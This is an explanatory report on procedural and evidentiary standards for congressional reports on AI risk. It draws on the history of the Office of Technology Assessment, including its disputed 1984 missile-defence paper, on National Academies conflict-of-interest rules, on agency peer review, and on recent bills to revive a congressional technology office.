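# Procedural and Evidentiary Standards for Congressional Reports on AI Risk

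## What a congressional AI risk report is, and three models for writing one

A congressional AI risk report is a document in which part of the United States Congress assesses dangers from artificial intelligence (AI), such as its use in cyberattacks or weapons, its effect on jobs, or the chance that people lose control of very capable systems. Such reports come from committees, task forces of members, the staff of individual members, and the support agencies that do research for Congress.

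Procedural standards for a congressional report on AI risk determine who requests it, who writes it, who reads the draft and who can stop it. Evidentiary standards determine what its claims must rest on and how it should express doubt. Congress's rules for its own reports deal mostly with votes, costs and filing deadlines, so anyone writing or judging an AI risk report has to look to bodies that have done similar work under written rules. The first is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which analysed technology for Congress from the early 1970s until it lost its funding in 1995. The second is the National Academies, a private body with a congressional charter whose volunteer committees write reports for government. The third is the executive agencies, which since 2005 have had to send their important scientific documents to outside reviewers.

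### Five documents that go by the same name

The most formal kind is the report that a committee files with a bill. *Publications of Congressional Committees* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) lists four main types of committee report: reports that accompany legislation, reports on oversight or investigations, conference reports that reconcile House and Senate texts, and activity reports at the end of a Congress. House rules require a committee to write a report when it sends a bill to the floor. Senate rules do not, though most Senate bills arrive with one. A committee uses this report to explain the bill and argue for its own position, so readers should expect some advocacy.

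*House Committee Reports* (Hudiburg and Davis, 2022) has a table of what the House requires in a committee report on a bill. The requirements include the names of members voting for and against in every roll-call vote, a Congressional Budget Office cost estimate if it arrives in time, the changes the bill would make to existing law, and any minority views (separate statements by members who disagree). A member who gives notice when the committee approves the bill gets at least two more working days to file views. The Senate allows three days, except for the Appropriations Committee, according to a glossary entry on *supplemental, minority, and additional views*. The House table includes no requirements on the quality of sources, the authors' interests or outside review.

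Investigative reports have even fewer content requirements. The Congressional Research Service has said that committees have "broad latitude" over what to include and how to arrange it. Both chambers still require room for minority views.

Staff reports follow even looser rules. They often appear as committee prints, a category that also includes draft bills and memorial tributes. Procedures vary by committee and formats are inconsistent, according to the government printer's guide to the series, GovInfo's *Congressional Committee Prints*. Part of a committee, such as the majority or minority staff, can issue a print alone, and ProQuest's *Committee Prints and Miscellaneous Congressional Publications* notes that the cover normally identifies the issuer. The right to file minority views applies to a committee's report, so members of the other party have no evident right to include their views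 in a print that one side's staff produced. A paper from a single member's office goes through no committee procedure.

Party leaders can also appoint a bipartisan task force or working group outside the committee system. The committee rules do not obviously apply to it. A footnote to the Senate Manual's *Rule XXVI Committee Procedure* defines "each committee" as standing, select and special committees, and an informal working group is none of these. Its founders decide how it takes evidence and whether its report includes dissenting views. Equal numbers from each party may partly substitute for minority views, but that depends on agreement among the members.

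Support agencies write under their own policies. The main ones are the Congressional Research Service, which Hudiburg and Davis describe in their closing note as nonpartisan shared staff working solely at the direction of Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs. Members of Congress don't sign these agencies' reports, so the reports have no committee votes or minority views.

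Finally, Congress can pass a law requiring an executive agency to write a report. The report may be published in a congressional series, since GovInfo lists reports of executive departments among the contents of the Congressional Documents, but the agency is still its author. It is a useful comparison for an AI risk report because the federal standards for expert advice and scientific review apply to it but not to the other models.

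### Where the federal rules stop

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) is the 1972 law on outside groups that advise the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) chapter, a covered group must file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings in the Federal Register, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes. The law covers only groups that exist to advise "the President or one or more agencies or officers of the Federal Government". A group must also have been established by a statute, the President or an agency, or be used by the President or an agency. The definition of "agency" comes from the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* and includes every authority of the federal government except those on a list that begins with "the Congress".

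The word "officers" is slightly ambiguous, since somebody could argue that a senator is an officer of the government. The findings at the start of the act remove most of the ambiguity, because Congress says there that it is concerned with groups that advise officers and agencies in the executive branch. A panel of AI experts that a committee chair convenes on the chair's own authority fails the second condition anyway. But FACA would cover a commission that Congress creates by statute to advise both itself and the President, unless the founding act provides otherwise.

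When a congressional committee considers a bill to set up a panel that will advise the executive branch, FACA requires the bill to mandate a membership that is "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The bill must also contain provisions against improper influence by the appointing authority or by any special interest. Congress has set no equivalent duty of balance for the experts who advise its own committees.

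The other main text is the Peer Review Bulletin, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in December 2004 and published in the Federal Register the next month. Its covering memorandum, Bolten's *M-05-03, Peer Review* (2004), went to the heads of departments and agencies. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) uses the definition of "agency" in federal paperwork law. *Title 44 United States Code* limits that definition to executive branch establishments and independent regulatory agencies, and excludes GAO by name. OMB also described the Bulletin as internal management of the executive branch, which gives nobody a right to sue over it.

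The gap is a little odd because OMB's definition of a scientific assessment includes "technology assessments", which is what OTA wrote for Congress. The strictest requirements apply to a highly influential scientific assessment, which is one that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or is of significant interest across agencies. Almost any serious assessment of AI risk would be controversial enough to qualify. An agency that published one would have to post the charge (the written questions it put to reviewers), the reviewers' names and credentials, their report, and its own written response, but a Senate committee that published the same text would not.

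The Bulletin also doesn't cover everything the executive branch writes. OMB exempted certain sensitive national security information, which matters for AI. An agency head may waive or defer review when an unavoidable legal deadline leaves no time for it, and a deadline in the law ordering the report could well qualify. The Bulletin applies to information that an agency distributes to the public, so a report that goes only to a committee and stays there arguably never triggers review. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* points out that OMB also kept significant power to decide which documents count as highly influential.

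In June 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance on "Gold Standard Science", a set of nine tenets that begins with reproducibility (OSTP, 2025). The guidance has the same limit as the older rules, since it concerns science that agencies generate and use.

House committees adopt their own rules at the start of each Congress and can add to the chamber's requirements for hearings and markups, as long as the two do not conflict, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). A committee could presumably use its rules to require outside review of its AI reports, without any new law.

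### Three models

Congress created OTA because it thought that neither the agencies nor its own mechanisms could supply independent and timely information about the effects of technology, which the 1972 act called "competent, unbiased information". Hahn and Chalk (1972), in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, expected contractors to carry out the assessments under the supervision of OTA's staff. In practice, according to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, a staff of about 200 did the research and writing, usually over one to two years, and hired contractors for particular analyses. Each major study had an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders who criticised the work and did not have to agree with one another. OTA kept full responsibility for the text. The director approved the finished report, and then the Technology Assessment Board, six senators and six representatives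 split equally between the parties, authorised its release. Congress funded OTA, starting with an authorisation of $5 million through June 1974.

The National Academies give government independent scientific advice under an 1863 charter. Their main product is the consensus study, which a committee of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts writes with help from staff. This description follows the National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, documents from around 2005. Federal agencies pay for most of the work. A sponsor helps frame the statement of task, the written question that the committee must answer and may not go beyond. After that, the sponsor has no control over the study and cannot suggest changes to the report. A second group of experts, anonymous to the committee, reviews the draft. All the committee members and the institution's officials sign off, and a member who disagrees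 may issue a dissent. FACA's definition of an advisory committee excludes these committees, but 1997 amendments require the Academies to give the public some access to their studies. Under their current principles, the National Academies treat the published report as a product of the institution, even though an independent committee wrote it.

In agency peer review, agency staff or contractors draft a document, and specialists who took no part in drafting it judge its methods and inferences. OMB told agencies to keep reviewers away from policy. Reviewers may assess whether a scientific judgment is reasonable, but the government decides how much uncertainty is acceptable. Reviewers comment on the draft but do not sign the final document. The agency responds to their comments, and accountable officials make the final decision, which may go against the reviewers. The agency bears the cost of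 the review, and OMB counted delay as part of that cost. An agency can usually skip peer review when it relies on the principal findings of an official Academies report, because OMB presumed that those findings have already had adequate review.

### Deserving belief and resisting dismissal

All three models serve two aims that are easily confused. The first is that the report should deserve belief, with claims that follow from good evidence and express as much doubt as the evidence warrants. The second is that opponents should find it hard to dismiss as politics. OMB combined these aims when it described the Bulletin's purpose as improving the "quality and credibility" of government science. Later in the same document, it separated scientific integrity, which covers things like the panel's expertise and whether its findings have support, from process integrity, which covers openness, defined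 procedures and the avoidance of "real or perceived" conflicts of interest. A conflict that is only perceived does not make a finding false, but it gives opponents a reason to attack the report.

The two aims often go together, since a careful outside reader both catches errors and gives the authors some protection from criticism. But a report can achieve one without the other. A minority staff report might get the science of some AI danger right and still persuade nobody in the majority. A task force might win every member's signature by cutting each sentence that anyone disliked, and end up with a report that is hard to attack because it claims very little. Some choices help with one aim and hurt the other. Reviewers may be franker if nobody publishes their names, but secrecy invites suspicion. The National Academies decline work for which the evidence base is insufficient, and avoid projects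 that would require value judgments, partly to protect their credibility. That policy probably does protect it, but if applied strictly to AI, it could also leave Congress without advice on the least understood dangers. A committee might reasonably want a frank account of those dangers even though the evidence is thin.

OMB gave a reason to expect that good procedure serves the second aim. It argued that fair and rigorous review can reduce the temptation for courts and legislators to second-guess an agency, citing Mark Powell's *Science at EPA* and Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch*, both about science advice to agencies. How far the argument applies to Congress is uncertain, because the people most tempted to second-guess a congressional report may sit on the committee that issued it.

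Anyone who wants to dismiss an AI risk report has four places to attack it:

- Who wrote it. Critics look at the authors' party, employers, funders and past statements. The National Academies warn committee members that a report loses credibility if people perceive its committee as biased. A funder's interest is a reason to check a finding, though it does not refute one.
- Who controlled it. Somebody chose the question, paid for the work and could have softened or buried the result. The Academies' rule against changes by sponsors is an answer to this charge. A majority staff report has no such answer if the chair who ordered it also approved the text.
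- What it rests on. A claim is exposed if outsiders cannot check its source, or if it leans on a single witness or a forecast. AI reports are especially open to this, because much of the evidence sits inside the companies that build the systems or behind classification.
- What it left out. This covers contrary studies, members who disagreed, and benefits as well as harms. Hahn and Chalk took care to point out that technology assessment is not a search for adverse effects alone. A document that sets out to assess only the dangers of AI invites the complaint, and its authors need a reason for the narrower scope that they can give in public.

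## Commissioning the report: who asks, who frames the question and who can block release

OTA's normal procedure divided control of a report among several people, including members of both parties. In 1984 the office published a paper without following most of that procedure, and the resulting dispute reached the Pentagon, the FBI and the Senate Ethics Committee.

### OTA's route from request to release

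A committee chair usually requested an OTA study, either personally or on behalf of the ranking minority member or a majority of the committee. The Technology Assessment Board and OTA's director could also start one. In practice, most requests came from the chair and the ranking member together, according to Princeton University, and many had the support of more than one committee.

The idea for a study often came from OTA. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) reported that OTA staff suggested studies to committee staff, who then "requested" them. A Senate aide told Warner that the office was continually "lobbying" legislators for work. This is a normal way for a support agency to learn what committees need, but it means that the name on a request does not reliably show who thought of the question.

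By the end of 1976, its third full year of operation, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had received 118 requests covering 173 subjects, which it described as far more than its resources allowed (OTA, 1977). Staff therefore screened requests, checking whether OTA had the people and money, whether it could supply useful information, and whether interest in Congress was broad and bipartisan. A screening committee also considered how Congress expected to use the result, who had a stake in the question and who might sit on the advisory panel.

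The director then took a proposal to the board, which had four criteria for approval: a current or likely national issue with real policy choices, a technology with marked, imminent and possibly irreversible effects, a study within OTA's budget and methods, and a contribution that OTA was especially well placed to make. Most AI dangers would easily meet the first two criteria, but it is less clear that anyone has adequate methods for assessing some of them. The board met about four times a year, for less than an hour on average, and usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation. OTA staff and the members' aides had already settled most disagreements in private.

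After approval, a small team took over, typically a full-time project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, with contractors doing large parts of the analysis. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of labour, industry and consumer groups, criticised the work at two or three meetings. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might then read the draft. The project team decided which of the reviewers' criticisms to accept.

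The final draft went to the director with a memo that described the study's history, its panelists and contractors, the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's responses. If the director approved, the report and the memo went to the board, which normally took about two weeks to authorise release. OTA then sent the report to the requesting committees and a summary to every member of Congress, and released the report to the public. The memo let politicians check that OTA had answered its critics without having to judge the science. A committee chair could ask staff for the same kind of memo today.

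### The question at the National Academies and at an agency

The sponsor of a National Academies study agrees on the statement of task with the Academies' staff before a study committee exists, and an executive committee of the Academies' governing board has to approve it. Negotiating the wording is the sponsor's main chance to influence the result.

The chance to frame the question can matter a lot. Suppose Congress asks whether current evidence demonstrates that AI systems can escape human control. A careful committee may have to answer no if the danger is plausible but has not happened. If Congress instead asks how such a loss of control could occur, the same committee will list alarming possibilities and perhaps never say how likely they are. Both reports could be accurate. A reader who sees the statement of task can at least tell why the committee answered as it did. The National Academies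 can also start a study without a sponsor, as they did with a climate review in 2025.

An agency that commissions its own science makes nearly all these choices alone. It picks the question, the authors and the budget, and it writes the charge for the reviewers, who join after it has framed the question. Congress felt the effects in the 1960s, when committees overseeing research spending relied on executive branch experts who would themselves spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher, a Republican, thought this left Congress "outmanned and outgunned", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026).

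| | OTA | National Academies | Agency's own science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Committee chair, usually with the ranking member; also the board or the director | Usually a federal agency; sometimes Congress or the Academies themselves | The agency, or Congress by law |
| Who frames the question | OTA staff propose, the board approves | Sponsor and Academies together | The agency, within any law that orders the study |
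| Who pays | Congress, through OTA's budget | Usually the sponsor | The agency |
| Who can stop release | The director or the board | The Academies' officials, but not the sponsor | The agency's leadership |

### The 1984 missile defence paper

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). OTA expected a formal request to study the subject, so it hired a former employee, the physicist Ashton Carter, to examine whether a space-based defence was plausible. Carter was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later became Secretary of Defense.

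The work cost $29,700. OTA's director, John Gibbons, could spend up to $30,000 exploring an issue without the board's approval, so the board never voted on the money. Warner offers no evidence that anyone set the price to avoid a vote, though the figure looks suspicious. The director had this allowance so that OTA could look into a subject before proposing a full study, which it was doing here. A formal assessment cost about $500,000.

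In November 1983, when the work was about half done, Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, both members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked for the results. They wanted the paper before a hearing in April. According to Warner, the senators asked OTA to publish it. OTA gave a slightly different account in its preface to Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984). It wrote that the senators wanted the paper made available to their committee, and that OTA was issuing it because others in Congress and the public would find it of interest. If the preface is right, wider publication was OTA's own decision.

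The board discussed missile defence before the paper came out. At its meeting on March 22, 1984, it ordered a full assessment of the new technologies. Senator Ted Stevens, the board's Republican vice-chairman, worried aloud there that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects.

Board members customarily saw a background paper at least three days before its release. OTA sent them Carter's paper on Monday, April 23, and Pressler released it the next day. At Wednesday's hearing, Gibbons read large sections of it aloud. According to Warner, Gibbons seemed to agree with Carter that the prospect of a successful defence with directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation".

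The board never formally approved the paper, and OTA's practice did not require it to. Under the 1972 act, "assessment activities" needed a request from a committee, the board or the director. The director and the board took this phrase to cover only full reports. Any member of Congress could ask for a background paper, and OTA could publish one without a vote.

OTA explained in the preface that a background paper differs from a full assessment, but few people who cited the paper took notice. Pressler presented it to the press as proof that there was "little or no hope" of exotic beam weapons removing the nuclear threat. The astronomer Carl Sagan recommended it as an OTA report. Former congressman John Anderson used it in a *New York Times* article to argue that no type of strategic defence could work, which went well beyond Carter's subject.

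On June 4 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". A study team from the SDI office, the Los Alamos laboratory and a group led by the physicist Robert Jastrow had all written detailed criticisms. Gibbons asked three outside experts to read the paper alongside the Pentagon's critiques: Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley, Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and William Perry, a former Undersecretary of Defense. All three praised the paper and told him not to withdraw it, and OTA kept it in circulation.

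Warner called the three reviewers unsympathetic to strategic defence. He had evidence for Townes, who had publicly opposed the programme, but gave none for Kent or Perry. Kent, a retired general, and Perry, a former Pentagon official, were not obvious partisans against a weapons programme. OTA's defence was weaker on the review process. Gibbons chose the reviewers himself when his own office was accused, and they gave their verdicts in telephone interviews. The board's chairman and vice-chairman, who came from different parties, could have picked the reviewers together and asked for written answers to written questions. Critics would then have had much less reason to allege partiality, even if the answers had been the same.

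The secrecy complaint was separate. Carter had a high security clearance and had visited the Livermore weapons laboratory. He and the OTA programme manager, Peter Sharfman, showed the draft to an Army missile defence official, who told them that it contained sensitive material controlled by the Energy Department and the SDI office, but they never obtained formal clearance from either. A Pentagon inquiry found that nobody in the department was deliberately at fault. One senator asked the FBI to investigate OTA, but the FBI declined to do so without a request from the board or an affected agency. Senator Orrin Hatch, a board member, took the matter to the Ethics Committee.

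Warner's account needs some caution. Heritage had taken a side, having published a paper in February 1984 whose title called space weapons "The Key to Assured Survival". But Warner took the procedural facts from board transcripts and interviews, and they mostly fit with OTA's preface. He had weaker evidence for his claim that OTA staff had set out to discredit SDI, which he inferred from Carter's links to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an opponent of the programme, and from the views of others involved. The most damaging criticism came from OTA's own advisory council, which told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the study and that he should publish nothing similarly flawed.

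After the full assessment appeared in 1985, Congress passed a law ordering another study. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) quotes the question from that law. Congress wanted to know whether the programme was technologically feasible and whether a defence could survive and function after a pre-emptive attack by an enemy with comparable technology. An accompanying conference report added the feasibility of the software. OTA therefore had more authority behind this study than the earlier one and could not be accused of inventing the question.

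The advisory panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the weapons laboratories and the physicist Richard Garwin. The SDI office's chief scientist attended as an invited observer. OTA concluded that a first-phase system might destroy anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of attacking warheads, and that determining whether directed-energy weapons were feasible would take several more years of research. OTA was still sceptical, but it stated its assumptions and credited the SDI programme with impressive technical achievements. The report does not independently confirm Carter's paper, because Sharfman again managed the OTA programme.

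OTA could not publish even this report in full, although a law had ordered the study. It delivered a classified version in August 1987 and then spent months negotiating over a public one. The Defense Department would not agree to publication of the last three chapters, on Soviet countermeasures. OTA left them out, but it printed their tables of contents, summarised their conclusions in the first chapter and complained in the preface that the department's position "stifles rational public debate".

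### Would Heritage's reforms have helped?

Warner thought OTA's quality controls were, overall, about as careful as those of the other congressional research agencies. He wanted to close the gap in OTA's controls for background papers and proposed ten changes, some of which would have helped in 1984.

The best option was to invite the relevant agency to comment on a draft and to print its comments as an appendix, as the General Accounting Office already did. The Pentagon's objections would then have reached readers with the paper instead of six weeks later. Agencies need a deadline for comments, because otherwise they can delay a report by not replying. Warner also suggested that OTA hire contractors with different viewpoints in clearly controversial cases. A second contractor would have cost perhaps another $30,000, which seems cheap in hindsight.

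He wanted OTA to state publicly that Carter's paper was not official. OTA had more or less said so in the preface, with little effect. A notice on the cover might have worked better, but probably not if the director still read the paper to a Senate committee as if he agreed with it.

Warner's proposal to cut the director's allowance from $30,000 to $20,000 would have done little, because it limited spending and the trouble came from publication. Carter's contract would have exceeded the lower limit, but the next one could have been priced at $19,700.

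Warner also wanted advisory panels to be able to veto all or part of a report that they judged biased or inaccurate. OTA chose panelists because they disagreed, so a veto would have given each faction a way to block the others. By Warner's own count, opponents of strategic defence outnumbered supporters by about four to one on the panel for the full assessment, so his reform would have given opponents the veto. His proposal would also have let panelists publish dissenting comments, which would not have created this problem.

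The proposal to require the board's approval for every publication is harder to judge. Under it, readers would have known whose document they were reading, but Carter's paper would probably have missed the April hearing, because the board had met in March and did not meet every month. Committees often want a quick answer, and an office that must vote on every short paper will produce fewer of them. A better rule might let staff answer privately without a vote but require some bipartisan check before the answer is published.

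Finally, Warner wanted the members of Congress on the board to nominate some panelists and reviewers and to review the appointment of all of them. OTA had already tried something similar.

### What a bipartisan board gives and what it can block

In March 1977 the board's chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, and its vice-chairman, Representative Marjorie Holt, signed a letter to Congress praising OTA's progress. By June, Holt had resigned from the board, complaining that Kennedy dominated the office. The founding director also left that year, and appropriators cut OTA's budget. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board had equal numbers from each party throughout, but that alone did not produce trust.

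Trust in OTA improved after the board stopped getting involved in hiring and choosing advisory panels, and after Gibbons became director in 1979 with a policy of staying out of partisan fights. By 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player". One headline is not much evidence, and the Federation of American Scientists has an interest because it is campaigning for a new OTA. Still, the sequence suggests that politicians should help decide which questions to ask and let someone else choose the authors.

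The board was split evenly between the two parties, so when both had agreed to a study, neither could easily describe it as the other side's project. A member could also vote to release a report without agreeing with it, because OTA kept responsibility for the contents.

If a board of twelve is split evenly between the parties and decides by majority, either party can block a study by voting together. On AI, one party might want to block a study of job losses, or the other a study of the costs of regulation. At OTA, most of the bargaining happened in meetings between staff, before any vote. Studies dropped at that stage left no public record, so outsiders could not tell whether the board was filtering out weak proposals or politically awkward ones.

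A different voting rule for release could make it harder for one party to block a report. OTA's board, which was split evenly between the parties, had to authorise publication, so a tie would have kept a report private. If the board instead had two weeks to object, and a report came out unless a majority voted to stop it, a tie would mean release. Suppressing a finished study would then require at least one vote from each party. The board would keep its full power over which studies to begin, where a refusal does less damage because there are no findings yet to hide.

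### The 2026 bill for a Congressional Office of Technology

On October 29, 2026, five House members introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, which would bring back the Office of Technology Assessment under a new name. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) lists the sponsors as four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. The bill expires if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

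The office would report on emerging trends in science and technology "of national importance". It would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. The office would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes an office that both parties help to run, with a fast track for urgent questions as well as longer assessments.

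The sponsors specified no funding. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked appropriators for $6 million to begin rebuilding OTA. An earlier attempt had cleared a committee by voice vote but did not make it into the final spending law. OTA's budget in fiscal 1984 was $14.84 million, before adjusting for inflation. An office with $6 million could answer many short questions, but it could not run OTA's old programme of 15 to 20 full reports a year.

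The four Democrats introduced a similar bill in 2023, and its text shows how they approached the problems that OTA ran into. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) would have amended the 1972 act in several ways:

- Any member of Congress could request an assessment, as well as any committee. The board would review each request, but the office would decide whether to take it on and would, where practicable, explain its decision to whoever had asked.
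- The majority and minority leaders would jointly appoint the board's senators, and the Speaker and the minority leader would jointly appoint its representatives. Under the 1972 act the Senate's president pro tempore and the Speaker made the appointments.
- The office could give briefings, documents and help with drafting bills without review by the board, if it was drawing on existing research and staff expertise.
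- The findings of completed analyses would have to become public, subject to the exceptions already in the act, such as security. Under the act as it stands, OTA "may" publish them.
- The board would report every year on how many requests came in, how many assessments the office undertook and how far they had got.

The 2026 bill is not identical, since neither the two-week deadline nor the one-year limit on borrowed staff appears in the 2023 text.

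Opening requests to every member makes sense if, as the Federation of American Scientists argues, OTA closed because too few members had ever used it. But the 2023 bill would also have required the office, as far as practicable, to do equal numbers of assessments for members of each party. OTA's strongest requests came from a chair and a ranking member together, and a joint request can't be assigned to either party. The rule might encourage members to ask separately so that each party could use up its share.

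The fast track could also repeat the events of 1984. Carter's paper would not have qualified for it under the 2023 wording, because the paper was new contract work. But a two-week answer about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon might qualify, and a senator could read it out at a hearing the next day as the office's conclusion. The office would need to label such answers clearly as staff responses, and its director would have to avoid treating them as anything more.

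The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) offers Congress another design. It proposes writing GAO's existing science and technology office into law, which would keep the work under the Comptroller General, without a board of members in charge. The same commission drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), which would set up a separate Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor.

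### What a committee should publish about its request

A committee that wants an AI risk report this year has no OTA to ask, but it can copy the useful parts of OTA's procedure by publishing a page about the request when work begins. The page should give the exact question, with any later changes and the reasons for them. It should name the people who asked, including any staff member, agency or outside group that suggested the topic or drafted any of the wording. It should also state who is paying and how much. Warner learned the price of Carter's paper by interviewing an OTA official, and the figure then appeared in a hostile article beside the limit it had narrowly missed. The figure would have done less harm if OTA had published it in the paper's preface.

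The entry on who may stop release needs the most care, because people other than the committee may have that power. Classification officials can remove material, as the Pentagon did in 1988, and a company that shares evidence under a confidentiality agreement may have a similar right. Each should have a deadline. If anyone blocks a passage, the committee should print the passage's heading and identify who objected.

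An entry for an imaginary report might read: "The committee asks how AI systems available by 2029 could help attackers disrupt the electric grid, how likely this is, and how good the evidence is. The chair proposed the question, and the ranking member added the part about evidence. The committee will pay two contractors $40,000 each from its own budget. The Department of Energy has 30 days to identify classified material. The chair and ranking member can withhold the report only by a joint written decision, which the committee will publish."

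## Choosing the authors and disclosing their interests

At OTA, salaried staff wrote the reports, and people with a stake in the technology gave advice. The National Academies ask outside volunteers to write their reports, so they need stricter rules about who may take part. The choice between staff and volunteer authors matters for AI because many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that build them, and many well-informed critics work for groups that want new laws.

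### Who writes, and what the public learns

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published the names of its advisers and panelists, which take up 23 pages of its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1994). A standing council of ten public members and the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service advised on the overall balance of OTA's work.

OTA could seat interested parties on its panels because they did not write the text or have to agree with it. But this made the staff's own opinions less visible. In 1984, Warner complained about the views of OTA's employees and its contractor, and a list of panelists could not resolve that complaint.

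The rules for Academies committees come from a lawsuit by animal-rights groups, who wanted access to a committee's deliberations on the care of research animals. In January 1997 a federal appeals court decided that FACA covered Academies committees. The Academies objected that agencies and lobbyists would compromise their independence, and that December Congress added a separate section to FACA for them, according to *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006), a critical study for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer health group.

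Under that section, a federal agency may use the advice of a committee that the Academies set up for it only if the Academies have met several conditions. They must publish the members' names and short biographies and let the public comment, before the appointments if practicable. The comment period lasts 20 days, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (POGO 2021). The Academies must also make their "best efforts" to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless they decide that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it. The membership must be "fairly balanced as determined by the Academy". The law gives the Academies a lot of discretion, since they decide what is balanced and which conflicts are unavoidable.

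Under the Peer Review Bulletin's disclosure rules, readers of agency documents learn more about the reviewers than about the authors. Agencies also have a mixed record with outside advisory committees. In 2004 GAO found that numerous agencies had avoided conflict-of-interest rules by calling their advisers "representatives" of a constituency. Only the Environmental Protection Agency collected information on advisers' biases, as Goozner and Maudlin recount.

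### Conflict, bias and balance

The National Academies have long treated interests and opinions differently. Their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) defined a conflict of interest as any "financial or other interest" that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. It defined bias as a view that a person held for largely intellectual reasons or through close association with a group. A conflict normally kept someone off a committee, but bias did so only if the person seemed unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The Academies often deliberately appointed people with opposing biases.

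The distinction between a bias and a conflict of interest was not always clear. A scientist known for a fixed position had a bias, but the serving president of a professional society that held the same position might have a conflict.

The National Academies adopted a new policy in September 2021. Candidates for study committees now fill in a *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, last revised in January 2025. The form treats only financial matters as conflicts. A candidate has a conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect their investments, or those of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. Holdings under $15,000 and diversified funds are exempt. A current job, paid consulting, a board seat or expert-witness work for an affected organisation is also a conflict, however small the payment. So is research funding, unless the funder awarded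 it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication.

These thresholds have some odd effects. POGO pointed out that a member of a drug-pricing committee could own just under $15,000 of stock in every drug company without having a conflict. A $500 consulting fee from one of those companies could disqualify the same person.

Candidates must also report information that does not disqualify them, including paid and unpaid work in the last five years for affected organisations and ties to organisations that have taken a public position on a central issue. They also list their own public positions, such as those in testimony, articles and social media posts. The Academies publish the relevant ties and statements when they announce the committee and again in its report.

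There is no numerical test for balance. The current policy, as quoted in a letter from the House Science Committee (2026), calls for considering "an appropriate range of perspectives" and whether members can be "objective and open-minded". People with strong views may serve if they are "open to new learning", which an outsider would probably find hard to check.

### Undisclosed ties to industry

Disputes over these committees go back decades. In 1980 an Academies board reported that most Americans did not need to cut down on cholesterol. Journalists then found that three of the people responsible for the report were food company officials and two had consulted for egg producers. The Academies overhauled the board, but Goozner and Maudlin thought the episode had little lasting effect on policy.

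Goozner and Maudlin checked the backgrounds of 320 people on 21 Academies committees over three years. At least 56 of them, or 18 percent, had a financial tie within the previous five years to a company or industry with a stake in the subject. The Academies had disclosed such ties on their website in only 46 percent of cases. Goozner and Maudlin also counted at least 66 members with pro-industry positions and only nine who worked for, or were closely identified with, environmental or public interest groups. They judged about half the committees unbalanced.

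The 18 percent includes past ties, which the Academies' policy at the time did not treat as conflicts, so it is not a rate of rule-breaking. The comparison of 66 with nine depends on how CSPI, an advocacy group, sorted people into camps. CSPI did not assess the quality of any report, and it conceded in its preface that nobody could know whether stricter rules would have improved the recommendations. The disclosure figure is more damaging, because the Academies might have had good reasons to appoint someone with industry ties but had much less reason not to tell the public about them.

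The issue came up again with two later reports. A 2011 report argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising. Nine of the panel's 19 members had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on the study, according to press reports that POGO cited. BioEdge's *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims* describes a review in *PLOS ONE* of the panel behind a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. The review found that six of the panel's 20 members had financial conflicts that the report did not disclose.

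The Academies accepted part of the criticism. On May 1, 2017, their president, Marcia McNutt, announced that future reports would contain the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*). An Academies official, James Hinchman, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that the idea had "gained more and more traction" in the previous couple of years. The Academies also began reviewing the 2003 policy.

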